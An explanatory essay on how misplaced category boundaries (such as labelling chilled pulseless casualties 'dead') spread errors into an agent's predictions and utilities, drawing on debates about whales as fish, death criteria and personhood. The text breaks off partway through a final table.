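# How wrong category boundaries spread errors through an agent's beliefs and utilities

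## Categories, beliefs and utilities: the parts of the problem

In decision theory and related fields, an agent is anything that holds beliefs about the world and chooses actions based on them, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Agents usually sort things into categories, such as alive and dead or human and non-human, and then predict and choose partly based on the category. A sorting mistake can therefore lead to errors in other beliefs and choices. A rescuer who wrongly takes someone for dead will also make wrong predictions about that person's body, will see no point in taking them to hospital, and may report the death to colleagues who never see the person.

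A category here means a set of cases that an agent treats alike for some purpose. Its boundary is the rule, explicit or learned, that decides which cases fall in it. The label is the category name that the agent stores for a case and uses in later steps. An agent's ontology is its whole stock of objects, variables and categories, the vocabulary in which it describes the world to itself. (Philosophers also use "ontology" for the study of what exists, which is a different matter.)

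### Why agents sort cases

Sorting things into categories lets an agent apply a little experience to many cases. *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba teaching text, describes someone who walks into an unfamiliar classroom and immediately knows what the chairs and the projector are for. If told that the projector has a halogen bulb, this person will probably assume that other projectors have one too. This belief about many projectors is based on only one, so if that one is unusual, the belief will be wrong about many others.

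Limits on memory make some sorting unavoidable. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015), which applies information theory to perception, points out that *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible states, and so can hold at most *n* bits about each thing perceived. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a casualty, such as whether the person is breathing or has wet clothes, have about a billion possible combinations. An agent that represents casualties with ten on-off elements can distinguish at most 1,024 of them.

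A shortage of data also pushes an agent to group cases into categories. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) traces abstraction to limited computing capacity, and adds that small samples or noisy signals can impose the same kind of limit. With a billion possible descriptions, a rescuer will hardly ever meet two casualties who match in every respect, and so cannot learn a survival rate from exact matches. The rescuer has to decide which differences to ignore and pool the cases that remain alike.

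Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compression that loses detail, formalises that decision as a choice of which details an agent can drop with the least loss, given a fixed amount of storage. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews work in which learners with limited capacity weigh the complexity of their model against the value they lose by acting on a simpler one. On this view a coarse category is not in itself an error. A rescuer loses nothing by ignoring eye colour, for example. But the loss is averaged over the cases the agent expects to meet, so lumping together everyone without a pulse may do almost no harm when an agent works on summer beaches and could still lead to deaths on a glacier.

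Everyday categories also have less sharp boundaries than their names suggest. Noba describes a 1978 experiment in which McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil. On borderline items, people changed their answers up to 22 percent of the time. An agent can record such doubt with a soft label, which keeps a probability for each category. A hard label takes less room but records one category as certain, so an agent that stores only the hard label loses the information about its doubt.

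### What an agent does with a label

An agent uses a label to predict features it has not observed. These predictions depend on the probability of a feature given the label, which is the proportion of cases with that label that have the feature. If 30 of the 40 parcels a warehouse has marked "fragile" contain glass, the probability of glass given that label is 0.75. This is usually written P(glass | fragile) = 0.75, where the upright bar means "given". Agents seldom know such proportions exactly, so they have to use estimates.

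An agent also uses labels to assign value. Decision theorists write an agent's preferences as utilities, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent needs to combine utilities with probabilities. The standard way is to calculate an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes the action, then adding up the products. An action with a one in four chance of an outcome worth 8, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 2. Hall, Métrailler-Mermoud and colleagues (2025) explain the same idea for numbers of survivors in *Use of the HOPE score to assess survival outcome*. If two patients each have a survival probability of 0.5, the expected number of survivors is one.

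For an agent that knows a case only by its label, the sum looks like this:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *c*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is the action, *c* the label, *o* an outcome, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. The label appears explicitly in the probability. It often appears implicitly in the utility too, because agents tend to describe what they want in terms of categories. For example, the goal "as many people alive as possible" uses two categories, *people* and *alive*.

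A wrong category can distort an agent's predictions and its utilities separately. An agent that wrongly labels someone "dead" may care about that person as much as about anyone else, but leave them behind because it predicts that treatment will fail. An agent that wrongly labels someone "non-human" may predict that person's movements, injuries and pain perfectly, but give none of these any weight. Better predictions would not correct the second agent's mistake, which is in its utilities.

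### The rescue example

One invented example illustrates all the kinds of error and the calculations that depend on them. A rescue agent, either a person or a machine, finds 100 people without a detectable pulse. Ninety are warm, and no treatment can revive them. The other ten are deeply chilled, and each has a 50% chance of recovery with treatment and no chance without it. The agent's only rule is that a person without a detectable pulse is dead, so it stores the hard label "dead" for all 100.

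The probability of recovery with treatment is thus 0 for a warm person and 0.5 for a chilled one. If the agent knows only that the label applies to a person, the probability is 0.05, because treating all 100 would save five on average. That figure is correct as a group average, but each member's probability is either 0 or 0.5.

The numbers and the neat division are made up. Prompt resuscitation does save some people whose hearts stop while they are warm, but in the example it is too late for these ninety. The chilled people have real counterparts. Kano, Nagama and colleagues (2026), in *Survival from cardiac arrest at a core temperature of 14.0 °C*, describe a 70-year-old woman who had fallen near her home in Sapporo, in air of about −10 °C, and could not move. The ambulance crew found no electrical activity in her heart. Her pupils were wide and her jaw was rigid. At the hospital her rectal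 temperature was 14.0 °C. Doctors connected her to a machine that circulates and oxygenates the blood outside the body, warmed her, and restarted her heart with a shock at 25.6 °C. She regained consciousness on the fourth day and went home after about two months, able to live independently.

A single case report can establish that such recoveries happen, but not how often. Hall and colleagues reviewed the patients in cardiac arrest from cold whom two Swiss hospitals had rewarmed with such machines between 2000 and 2022. Of 46 patients, 11 survived, or 24 percent. The even chance in the example is about twice that rate. Doctors had judged these patients worth the attempt, so the rate among all the pulseless people a rescuer might find in the snow could well be lower. The example uses one half to make the arithmetic easy, but the argument only needs the chance to be well above zero.

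### Four kinds of error

Suppose there is one more person besides the 100, who does have a pulse, but a very slow and faint one. The agent feels for it briefly, misses it, and stores the label "dead". This is a *mislabelled case*, a single case placed on the wrong side of a boundary that is not at fault. By the agent's own rule, this person is alive. This error is likely in the cold. *Accidental Hypothermia*, a medical review (Paal, Pasquier and colleagues, 2022), warns that vital signs in a chilled person may be extremely hard to detect, and advises rescuers to search for a full 60 seconds. An electrocardiogram, an ultrasound image or a trace of carbon dioxide in the breath can help. All of these checks apply the existing rule more carefully, which is enough to correct a mislabelled case.

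Applying the rule more carefully does not help the ten chilled people, because a rescuer could check for an hour and still find no pulse. If "dead" means that no treatment offers a chance, then the rule "no pulse, therefore dead" is false of all ten, and it will be false of the next ten. This is a *misplaced boundary*, a rule that puts a whole group of cases on the wrong side. Adding other common signs of death to the rule may not move the boundary far enough, because several of them fail in the same people. Paal and colleagues say that rigidity is not a reliable sign of death in a chilled patient, and that neither a heart without electrical activity nor fixed, wide pupils should stop an attempt at rewarming. The woman in Sapporo had all three signs. A better boundary is available, because Paal and colleagues accept some signs as decisive even in the cold, including fixed discoloration where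 blood has settled in the body.

Now suppose the agent replaces the word "dead" with "pulseless". The new label correctly applies to all 100 people, but it still covers two groups, one with no chance and one with an even chance, so any decision the agent makes about "the pulseless" applies to both. This is a *missing distinction*, one label covering groups that differ in something the agent needs to predict or cares about. Emergency medicine makes the distinction that the agent lacks. Paal and colleagues call cardiac arrest from cold fundamentally different from cardiac arrest in a warm patient, with different treatment and different outcomes. The agent needs another variable, temperature, and a category that uses it.

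The misplaced boundary and the missing distinction concern the same ten people. Nothing about their hearts or their temperatures changes between the two descriptions. What changes is the meaning that the agent gives to the label. If the label means "beyond help", it is false of the ten. If it means "no pulse found", it is true of them, and the fault lies in what it leaves out. (Philosophers dispute whether a boundary can be false at all or only more or less useful, but once an agent attaches a testable meaning to a label, the label can at least be false of a case.)

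The two faults need different repairs. An agent with a misplaced boundary can move the ten to a category it already has, "alive". An agent whose only categories are "has a pulse" and "pulseless" has nowhere to move them, since they plainly have no pulse. In practice the two faults occur together. The agent that moves the ten to "alive" may find that it expects living people to breathe and to survive an hour's wait, in which case it also needs a third category. Nor can it redraw a boundary by temperature if it never recorded anyone's temperature. Many agents, including humans, also use labels inconsistently. They apply "dead" because a pulse is missing, then reason as though it meant "beyond help". Such an agent makes both errors at once, and each can hide the other. If challenged on the label, for example, the agent can correctly point out that there is no pulse.

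The last kind of error is a *wrong variable*, a concept to which nothing in the world corresponds closely enough for any boundary to work. Suppose the agent records a "time of death" to the second, and treats everything before that instant as life and everything after it as death. In *Between life and death*, a review of what happens in a brain deprived of oxygen, Charpier (2023) argues that models of this kind no longer fit the physiology. The brain's electrical rhythms change, then fall silent. A slow wave follows as the neurons lose their electrical charge, and then there is a final silence. If oxygen returns in time, much of the sequence can run in reverse, and this recovery has its own characteristic wave. Neither the first silence nor anything before it is a point of no return, and nobody yet knows where that point lies. If this is right, moving the time of death by a few minutes will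 not fix the agent's record, because the mistake is requiring a single instant.

Whether it is right is disputed. The participants in the forum behind *International guideline development for the determination of death* agreed that dying is a process, but held that death is an event within it, a point at which a doctor can determine that the person has died. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* disputes Shemie's claim that death cannot be a moment because organs and cells die at different rates. It argues that those rates concern cells, whereas the organism dies at the moment when it irreversibly loses its unity as a working whole. Charpier combines the process and event views in a mixed model, in which the two waves mark events within a continuous decline. Death is therefore an example of a wrong variable only if it has no true instant. If it has one that rescuers cannot observe,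 the agent has the smaller problem of measurement.

The agent may not need to settle the question to make its decision, though. It could replace "time of death" with the chance of recovery if treatment begins now, which makes sense whether or not death is an instant. Hospitals already do something similar. Hall and colleagues describe how doctors once used a single cutoff for blood potassium to decide whether to rewarm a patient, and how guidelines now recommend the HOPE score, which estimates the probability of survival from six variables, including age, temperature and how the patient became cold. Current practice rules out rewarming below a score of 10 percent. That rule would have excluded 17 of the 46 Swiss patients, all of whom died, and none of the 11 who survived, though the sample is small. Doctors still need a cutoff in order to act, but they apply it only when they make the decision,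 with the estimated probability available to them.

Missing distinctions and wrong variables together make up *ontology errors*. The agent can repair them only by changing its categories or the variables behind them, no matter how carefully it relabels things within the existing categories.

### Ryle's "category mistake"

All four errors differ from what philosophers call a category mistake, which is ascribing a property to something of the wrong logical type. Gilbert Ryle coined the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, he observed that "Saturday is in bed" is absurd in a way that "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, and concluded that Saturday and Ryle belong to different ontological categories. In *The Concept of Mind*, he argued that mind-body dualism rests on such a mistake.

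"The woman in the snow is dead" is a false statement, not a category mistake. A woman can be dead, but this one can still be helped, as a thermometer and a rewarming machine can show. "Saturday is in bed" is a category mistake, and no instrument could test it. Misclassifications are easy to confuse with category mistakes, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a dictionary that defines it as assigning to something a quality that one can properly assign only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", the definition covers ordinary false statements, including the rescuer's "dead" and every other misclassification.

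The wrong variable comes closest to Ryle's idea, since the question "at which second did she die?" may also have no good answer. But here the reason is empirical. Charpier's case against an instant of death rests on recordings from neurons, and different recordings could have supported the existence of such an instant.

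## What makes a category boundary wrong

The rescue agent's rule "no pulse, therefore dead" is false of the ten chilled people only if "dead" means "beyond help". Writers disagree about whether such a boundary can be wrong, and about what would make it wrong. Some treat boundaries as conventions, which can be inconvenient but never false. Others judge a boundary by how well an agent can predict with it. But the boundaries of categories such as *person* and *murder* seem to depend on what people value, so an agent could predict everything correctly and still draw them in the wrong place.

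### Boundaries as conventions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends the convention view in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) broadcast. He starts from a popular argument that the Bible is wrong to say a big fish swallowed Jonah, because the creature was evidently a whale and whales are not fish. Alexander replies that the ancient Hebrews were free to call a whale a fish, and that doing so would not have been a mistake even if they had sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea.

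*Borders Are Subjective*, a blog post about the essay, quotes the distinction behind this claim. It is a "brute fact" that the Zambezi River is full of angry hippos, but "negotiable" that the river is Namibian territory. Similarly, it is a brute fact that whales have little hairs, but negotiable that they are not a kind of fish.

The argument assumes that people can state every fact about a whale without using the word "fish", and that applying the word adds no further claim about the whale, only a decision about which animals to group it with. If both premises are true, two people who agree on all the facts about whales have nothing left to be right or wrong about, even if one says "fish" and the other says "mammal".

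Alexander thinks some boundaries are better than others. He compares choosing a category to choosing a border between Israel and Palestine. Some proposals would be stupid, because they would achieve none of the goals people have in settling a land dispute, but no proposal would be factually incorrect. He also imagines King Solomon dividing responsibility for animals between a ministry for *dag* (Hebrew for fish) and a ministry for *behemah* (land animals). Catching whales takes ships and sailors, so Solomon has a good reason to give whales to the ministry for *dag*, and a ministry of mammals would serve him badly.

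In another version of the convention view, common usage fixes the boundary, so a single speaker can be wrong about a category but a whole community cannot. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, an extract from an essay in the volume *Folkbiology*, questions whether anyone could show a well-established everyday classification to be wrong. On this account, whales really were fish for as long as people generally counted them as fish. People changed their minds for bad reasons, but now that almost all educated people are confident that whales are not fish, they are right.

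For Alexander, the rescue agent's boundary is a bad tool because it defeats the agent's purpose of saving people. Someone who judges boundaries by prediction would also tell the agent to change it, so the two views often lead to the same advice. They differ when someone has a purpose that accurate beliefs do not serve. For example, a rescue service that reports what share of living casualties it saved could improve the figure by labelling doubtful cases "dead". That boundary would serve the service's purpose well, so Alexander could object to the purpose but could not call the boundary false.

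### Boundaries as predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued instead that dolphins should not be classed as fish in "Where to Draw the Boundary?", a February 2008 essay. MinibearRex reproduces a summary of it in *Seq Rerun Where to Draw the Boundary*. Someone might define "fish" as salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, and say that this is only a list, so it cannot be wrong. Yudkowsky answers that the speaker should stop playing games and take dolphins off the list, because the definition groups things that do not belong together.

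Zack Davis, an essayist who has argued at length against Alexander's position, explains "belonging together" in terms of probability. If an agent uses a label to infer features it has not observed, applying the label adds a claim about the case, so Alexander's second premise fails. Someone who has never seen a dolphin but learns that it is a water-dwelling animal can correctly guess that it has fins and a streamlined body. They might also wrongly guess that it lays eggs, since 97 percent of known fish species do.

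Davis accepts the sailors' grouping of dolphins with sharks, which are similar in shape and habitat, and a word that covers both is useful at sea. He also accepts grouping dolphins with monkeys and horses, which they resemble in ways that matter more to a biologist. He accepts both because each reflects a real pattern in the animals. In his view, a boundary is wrong if it follows no such pattern or discards patterns that its users need. He and Alexander therefore disagree less about dolphins than their slogans suggest.

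Ancestry does not clearly favour Yudkowsky's list. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes a 2021 Twitter thread in which Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, insisted that dolphins are fish. He pointed out that if ancestry defines "fish", then mammals are fish too. Lungfish, for example, are more closely related to mammals than to salmon, so any branch of the family tree that includes both lungfish and salmon also includes mammals.

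In the later essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis considers a more basic objection, that sorting animals by ancestry is an arbitrary choice, of interest mainly to specialists. He replies that closely related creatures tend to be more alike in general, so ancestry helps to predict features that nobody has examined yet. This is a good reason for biologists, whose questions are open-ended, but a weaker one for a fishing crew that only needs to know how deep to set its nets. Davis has accepted that if ancestry gave almost no useful information, people should sort by something else.

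A defender of convention might say, "I call dolphins fish, and I still predict that they bear live young." Davis's answer also applies to the rescue example. An agent that calls all 100 people "pulseless" and predicts from that label alone gives each of them a 5 percent chance of recovery. If it gives the chilled people a 50 percent chance, it must be storing the difference between warm and chilled somewhere, so it has a second category, even if it has no word for it. Alexander's claim is plausible for the words people say aloud, but much less so for the categories they draw conclusions from.

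### The cost of a category in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a poor boundary costs. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The unit of uncertainty is the bit. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a person would recover with treatment. If it knows only that the person is one of the 100, the probability is 0.05, and the uncertainty is 0.286 bits. If it also knows who is warm and who is chilled, it has no uncertainty about the 90 warm people and 1 bit about each of the ten chilled people. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 bits. Using a single label for everyone adds 0.186 bits of uncertainty per person, about two-thirds of the 0.286 bits. The other 0.100 bits remain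 because each chilled person has an even chance of recovering, and sorting people by temperature cannot remove that uncertainty.

Now suppose the agent sorts people by hair colour instead. Half have dark hair and half have fair hair, with 45 warm and five chilled people in each group. The chance of recovery is 5 percent in both groups, so the uncertainty about recovery stays at 0.286 bits. Hair colour gives more information about each person than "warm or chilled" does, a full bit rather than 0.469 bits, because the two hair colours are equally common while most people are warm. But none of that bit is about recovery. The temperature boundary is better for predicting recovery, whichever boundary anyone prefers and even if the agent does not care whether the casualties live.

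These figures are for an agent that knows the correct average. An agent that takes "dead" to mean "no chance" does worse. A standard scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave the right probabilities, the average penalty equals the uncertainty. But if the agent gave recovery a probability of 0 and someone recovers, the penalty is infinite. Even if the agent gives everyone a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery, its average penalty is still 0.500 bits.

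| How the agent predicts recovery with treatment | Average penalty, in bits per person |
|---|---|
| No chance for anyone | infinite |
| One chance in a thousand for everyone | 0.500 |
| 5 percent for everyone | 0.286 |
| 5 percent for each hair colour | 0.286 |
| No chance if warm, 50 percent if chilled | 0.100 |

The penalties measure two of the errors in the rescue example separately. Raising the agent's probability for the whole group from 0.1 percent to 5 percent lowers its penalty by 0.213 bits, the part caused by its false belief about the group. Separating warm people from chilled ones lowers the penalty by another 0.186 bits, the part caused by the missing distinction.

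Prediction alone cannot show that a category is too narrow. If an agent knows the true proportions, splitting a category never increases its average penalty, so it could keep splitting until every person had their own category. Limited memory and data stop it. Davis illustrates how categories can reduce the number of probabilities needed, using an invented factory that sorts objects by colour and shape, each on an eight-point scale, and by whether they contain vanadium, a metal. Most of the objects are either blue, egg-shaped and rich in vanadium, or red, cube-shaped and without it. A full table of combinations needs 128 probabilities, while a model with three categories (blue eggs, red cubes and everything else) needs 57. The shorter description loses nothing in his example because, once an object's category is known, its colour reveals nothing more about its shape.

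A count of bits also ignores how far off a wrong answer is. Davis considers a number picked at random from 1 to 8. An agent can learn whether it is odd or even, or whether it is in the lower or upper half. Either fact rules out four of the eight numbers and so gives exactly 1 bit. But if the agent then guesses the number, and its error is the square of the distance between the guess and the truth, the average error falls from 5.25 to 5 after learning "odd or even", and to 1.25 after learning "lower or upper half". The halves are therefore more useful to an agent that needs an approximate answer.

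Davis measures error in the same way in the factory. It averages 13.63 when the machine has no information about an object, and 1.38 when it has the object's category, which is one of three. He then redraws the categories with an irregular boundary that puts some of the wrong objects among the blue eggs. The irregular categories are still informative, but their error is 4.12, about three times as large as that of the original categories. If the machine only has to predict shape and vanadium, both errors are smaller, but the original categories still have the lower one, at 0.69 compared with 1.81.

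Someone may choose the irregular boundary because they profit from the errors it causes. Davis imagines that the engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns part of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays two dollars for everything that the machine labels a blue egg and one dollar for everything it labels a red cube. If the engineer subtracts the supplier's revenue from the error, the irregular boundary gives the lowest total. Davis regards this as partial deception, because the engineer gives up accuracy in exchange for other people's mistaken payments. The rescue service that labels doubtful cases "dead" to improve its figures also partly deceives the people who read its reports.

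### National borders and shared words

Davis rejects Alexander's comparison with national borders. When the United States bought Alaska from Russia, the map changed because control of the land changed, and nobody's predictions got worse. But if the sorting machine starts to label red cubes as blue eggs, another machine wears out its drill on them. Davis adds that a country is not a device for prediction, since nobody infers a traveller's probable country from their latitude and then uses the country to guess their longitude. For him, the "boundary" of a category is just a picture of a set of probabilities, and nobody can move it without changing them.

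But borders do support predictions about how people will behave. Once people agree that a town is in Namibia, a visitor can predict which police will answer a call and which courts will hear a case. These predictions are reliable because people coordinate their behaviour around the border. Official categories can work the same way. If a country's courts count certain patients as dead, the label becomes a good guide to whether an insurer will pay out. Agreement on a convention can therefore create a pattern that did not exist before, and to that extent make the convention true.

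Agreement has this power only over what people do. A law that counted everyone without a pulse as dead would change how doctors behave, and so how many chilled people they saved. But it would not change what would happen to a chilled person if warmed, which is what the rescue agent needs to predict.

Because people share words, one group can also make a category less informative for everyone else. Davis gives the example of a job market in which two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one-third have high pay and a grand title. A job seeker can infer the pay with certainty from the title, which therefore gives 0.918 bits of information about pay. Then employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs, perhaps to please their staff. Grand titles now go with low pay as often as with high pay, so a title gives only 0.252 bits. The workers with the new titles benefit only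 as long as outsiders still take a grand title to mean high pay.

Davis says that adopting a less accurate category is functionally the same as lying some of the time. In his example, a dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The dealer may have lied, or may use "gold" for all gold bars and for silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. In both cases, a third of the "gold" is silver, and a buyer who sees only the receipt should expect the same delivery.

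The equivalence holds only if the buyer sees nothing else. A buyer who can read the serial numbers and knows the dealer's rule can be sure that any "gold" bar with an even number is gold. Serial numbers don't help against a dealer who lies at random. An unusual boundary that its users announce and apply consistently is therefore less harmful than lying at the same rate, though it still makes the word less useful.

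### Boundaries that depend on values

An agent must decide what to predict before it can compare boundaries by their predictions. The rescue agent prefers temperature to hair colour because it wants to know who will recover, but a wigmaker might prefer hair colour. Davis accepts this, and argues that values determine which features an agent needs to predict and how much each error matters, after which the facts determine the best boundary. For example, a chemist who had never heard of human beings would have no reason to group together the substances that people call poisonous. The theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog, so a list of poisons for humans differs from one for dogs. But once someone specifies the species, the dose and the outcome, an experiment can show which substances belong on the list.

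Yudkowsky thinks that values go deeper than this, and in 2008 he described two imaginary poisons to show how. One completely destroys a kidney. The other destroys most of the brain, but leaves enough of its lowest part to keep the body breathing for as long as a hospital feeds it. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal, because a person can live with one kidney. Yet both poisons destroy an organ. According to Yudkowsky, people put the line between them because they care much more about the brain. He calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on an agent's exact utilities. (He was also explaining why a machine that learned "paperclip" or "smiling face" from examples might not draw the line where its makers would.)

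One objection to the example is that even an observer with no feelings about either organ would have a good predictive reason to separate the two poisons. Someone who loses most of their brain will never again speak, work or recognise a friend, whereas someone who loses a kidney may live much as before. But that observer could also sort poisons into three categories: those that damage the body, those that end all awareness, and those that stop the heart. The predictions would be at least as good, though the observer could not use them to decide whether "fatal" should cover only the last category or the last two.

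Davis's division of labour between values and facts works for poison because people can specify the outcome, death, separately from the substance, but it works less well when the category is itself what people value. If "person" means "a being that it is wrong to kill without a very good reason", a researcher cannot measure that wrongness separately and then look for the boundary that best predicts it. The researcher could predict which beings people *say* it is wrong to kill, but people might be mistaken about that, as they have been before.

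### Errors that pass through definitions

People define some categories in terms of others, so an error in one can pass into the next. Yudkowsky defines a fatal poison roughly as a substance that, when given to a human, causes that human to enter a state that people classify as "dead". An experimenter can use this definition to test a substance, provided they already know where to draw the line around "dead".

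Suppose a drug makes people so cold that their hearts stop, but doctors can revive all of them by rewarming them carefully. A rescue agent that counts everyone without a pulse as dead will classify the drug as a fatal poison, even if it has observed every effect of the drug correctly. Repeating the experiment won't correct the error, because each test uses the same faulty boundary. If the agent defines a killer as someone who causes a death, it will also record whoever gave out the drug as a killer.

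An agent has more chances to notice a mistake in an ordinary prediction. If it concludes from "dead" that a person cannot wake up, the person waking up would contradict that prediction. But if it concludes from "dead" that the drug is fatal, it has no separate observation of fatality to check this against, so it can find the mistake only by going back to the category "dead".

A concept defined in terms of "dead" can still be correct when the boundary of "dead" is wrong. The agent will classify cyanide correctly if the people cyanide poisons are warm and beyond revival, since they count as dead under the old boundary and under any better one. The error affects only substances whose effects fall in the region that the agent misclassifies. An agent could misjudge one pulseless person in ten and still have a perfect list of poisons, as long as no substance on the list acts by chilling.

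*Murder* is roughly the unlawful and intentional killing of a person, so it depends on at least two other categories. A mistake about who is dead or who is a person can produce a mistake about murder. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped in 1990. Doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking but shows no sign of awareness. She could breathe on her own but depended on a feeding tube. Her husband asked the courts to let doctors remove the tube, and her parents opposed him for years. Doctors removed it in March 2005, and she died later that month.

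The public argument over whether this was murder combined several questions. Brain scans and examinations could help to show whether she had any prospect of recovery. There was no serious doubt that she was legally alive, because the lower part of her brain still worked. Another question was whether she was still a person, or whether the person had died in 1990 and left a living body. A scan could show exactly which parts of her brain remained, but this would answer the question only if people had already agreed which parts matter. Even then, the answer would not have settled whether the removal was murder, because that also depended on whether it was lawful, and the courts allowed it on the ground that she would have wanted it.

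### From the heartbeat to the brain

The legal criteria of death show how moving a boundary that many definitions use affects other categories. For most of history, doctors didn't need to choose between the heart, the lungs and the brain as the sign of life, because all three usually failed within minutes of one another. When the heart stops, the brain runs out of oxygen, and when the brain stops, breathing stops and then the heart does. A missing pulse was therefore a good indication that the lungs and brain had failed or soon would.

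Mechanical ventilators, which came into wide use in the 1950s, broke this connection. A patient whose whole brain had permanently stopped working could now have warm skin and a beating heart. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting such patients as dead. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law drafted for American states in 1981, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

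Once a new machine came into use, the category "alive" covered two groups of patients with very different prospects, so it was missing a distinction that mattered for prediction. Doctors could have added that distinction with a new label, such as "heart beating, brain function lost". Calling these patients "dead" did not help doctors predict what would happen to them any better than that label would have.

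The step mattered because many other categories depend on "dead". If only the loss of heartbeat and breathing counts as death, a surgeon who removes a beating heart for transplant kills the donor. If the loss of all brain function also counts, the donor was already dead. When the donor is in hospital because someone shot him in the head, the heart-and-lung criterion lets the gunman claim that the surgeon caused the death. The new boundary changed who counts as a killer, who can be a donor, and when a husband or wife becomes a widower or widow.

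Whether the old boundary was wrong depends on whether people changed what they meant by "dead". If the word always meant that the organism had permanently stopped working as a whole, then a heartbeat was only ever evidence of life, and the old rule became a misplaced boundary when ventilators made that evidence poor. On this reading, evidence can also count against the new brain criterion. Some bodies that doctors have declared dead by that criterion have continued to heal wounds, and even carry pregnancies, with a ventilator's help. Critics say this looks a lot like an organism working as a whole.

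If "dead" just meant whatever people commonly agreed to call dead, nobody made a mistake. The patients would have been alive until usage changed, much as whales were fish in the MIT Press Reader's account. That is harder to accept for a patient than for a whale, because whether a surgeon had killed someone would depend on how people commonly used the word in the year of the operation.

Both criteria in the American model law require the loss to be irreversible, and a chilled person who can recover has not irreversibly lost anything. People who disagree about whether the heart or the brain matters more can therefore still agree that the rescue agent is wrong about the ten. But whether a loss is irreversible depends on the available treatment, so a person whom a rewarming machine could save may be beyond help if the nearest machine is a day's journey away.

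### The chimpanzee as a possible person

Yudkowsky also asks whether it is murder to shoot a chimpanzee that is not threatening anyone. The answer depends on what makes something a person. Defining a person by human DNA includes Schiavo and excludes chimpanzees. Defining a person by the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror includes some chimpanzees and excludes Schiavo, but it also excludes young babies. Requiring a working cerebral cortex (the outer layer of the brain, on which thought depends) includes both babies and chimpanzees. Taken literally, though, it excludes a deeply chilled woman whose brain activity has stopped for an hour, then includes her again when she warms up.

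Laboratories can determine who passes each of these tests, but not which test defines a person. Yudkowsky complains about people who announce that Schiavo simply was a person because of her DNA, or simply was not because of her damaged cortex, as though this settled the moral question. Each side presents a fact and assumes that it is the one that matters.

Facts can still change people's minds about the definition. Someone who favours the mirror test and learns that young babies fail it will probably give up the test rather than conclude that babies are not persons. Someone who requires a working cortex may add "or one that can recover" after reading about the woman in Sapporo. In both cases, the evidence shows that the definition conflicts with a judgement the person holds more firmly. Someone without that judgement could accept the same evidence and keep the definition.

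A mistake about persons is therefore harder to discover than the rescue agent's mistake about death. If chimpanzees are persons but an agent's category of person excludes them, its categories of murder and victim exclude them too, and the agent may never make a wrong prediction that reveals the mistake.

A single boundary can also depend on both evidence and values. Hospitals that do not rewarm patients with a HOPE score below 10 percent are, in effect, classifying them as "beyond help". Research can show whether one in ten patients with a score of 10 percent survives, and how many survivors a different cutoff would exclude. But it cannot settle whether one survivor justifies nine unsuccessful attempts, because that depends on how much people value the life, what the attempts cost, and whether another patient needs the machine.

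An agent that cannot settle a boundary can sometimes still act. Yudkowsky mentions the cautious policy of treating a being as a person whenever it might be one. An agent could also use a soft label, such as a 0.3 probability that a chimpanzee is a person. A 0.5 probability that a chilled casualty will recover becomes 0 or 1 once doctors have tried to revive them. The chimpanzee's 0.3 might change with new arguments or new facts about chimpanzees, but no single observation will turn it into 0 or 1 unless the agent has already decided what a person is.

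## How a wrong label changes later predictions

An agent that can't tell which category a case belongs to can still combine what it knows about each possible category. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* gives the example of a gardener whose strawberries are being eaten by either rabbits or beetles. A fence would keep out rabbits but not beetles. Suppose the chance of rabbits is 0.6 and the chance that a fence stops them is 0.9 (both numbers are invented). The fence then has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54 chance of saving the strawberries.

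The general rule for predicting whether a case *x* has a feature *f* is

P(*f* | *x*) = Σ P(*f* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*)

The sum runs over every category *c* that the case might belong to, where the case belongs to exactly one of them. P(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the case belongs to *c*, given *x*, everything the agent has observed about it. P(*f* | *c*, *x*) is the probability that a case in *c* with those observed details has the feature *f*. The rule is a theorem of probability theory, so it introduces no error of its own.

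Agents often simplify the rule in two ways, and each can introduce errors. One is to keep only the most likely category and treat it as certain, which reduces the sum to a single term. The other is to assume that the label *screens off* the details of the case, meaning that the details add nothing to the prediction once the agent knows the label, and so to use P(*f* | *c*) in place of P(*f* | *c*, *x*).

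Suppose a rescuer briefly checks a deeply chilled casualty and feels no pulse. A faint pulse is easy to miss, so the rescuer assigns a probability of 0.8 to "pulseless" and 0.2 to "has a pulse". With treatment, chilled people without a pulse have a 0.5 chance of survival, as before, while pulseless people in general have a 0.05 chance. Assume that anyone with a pulse has a 0.9 chance.

| How the rescuer predicts survival | Calculation | Result |
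|---|---|---|
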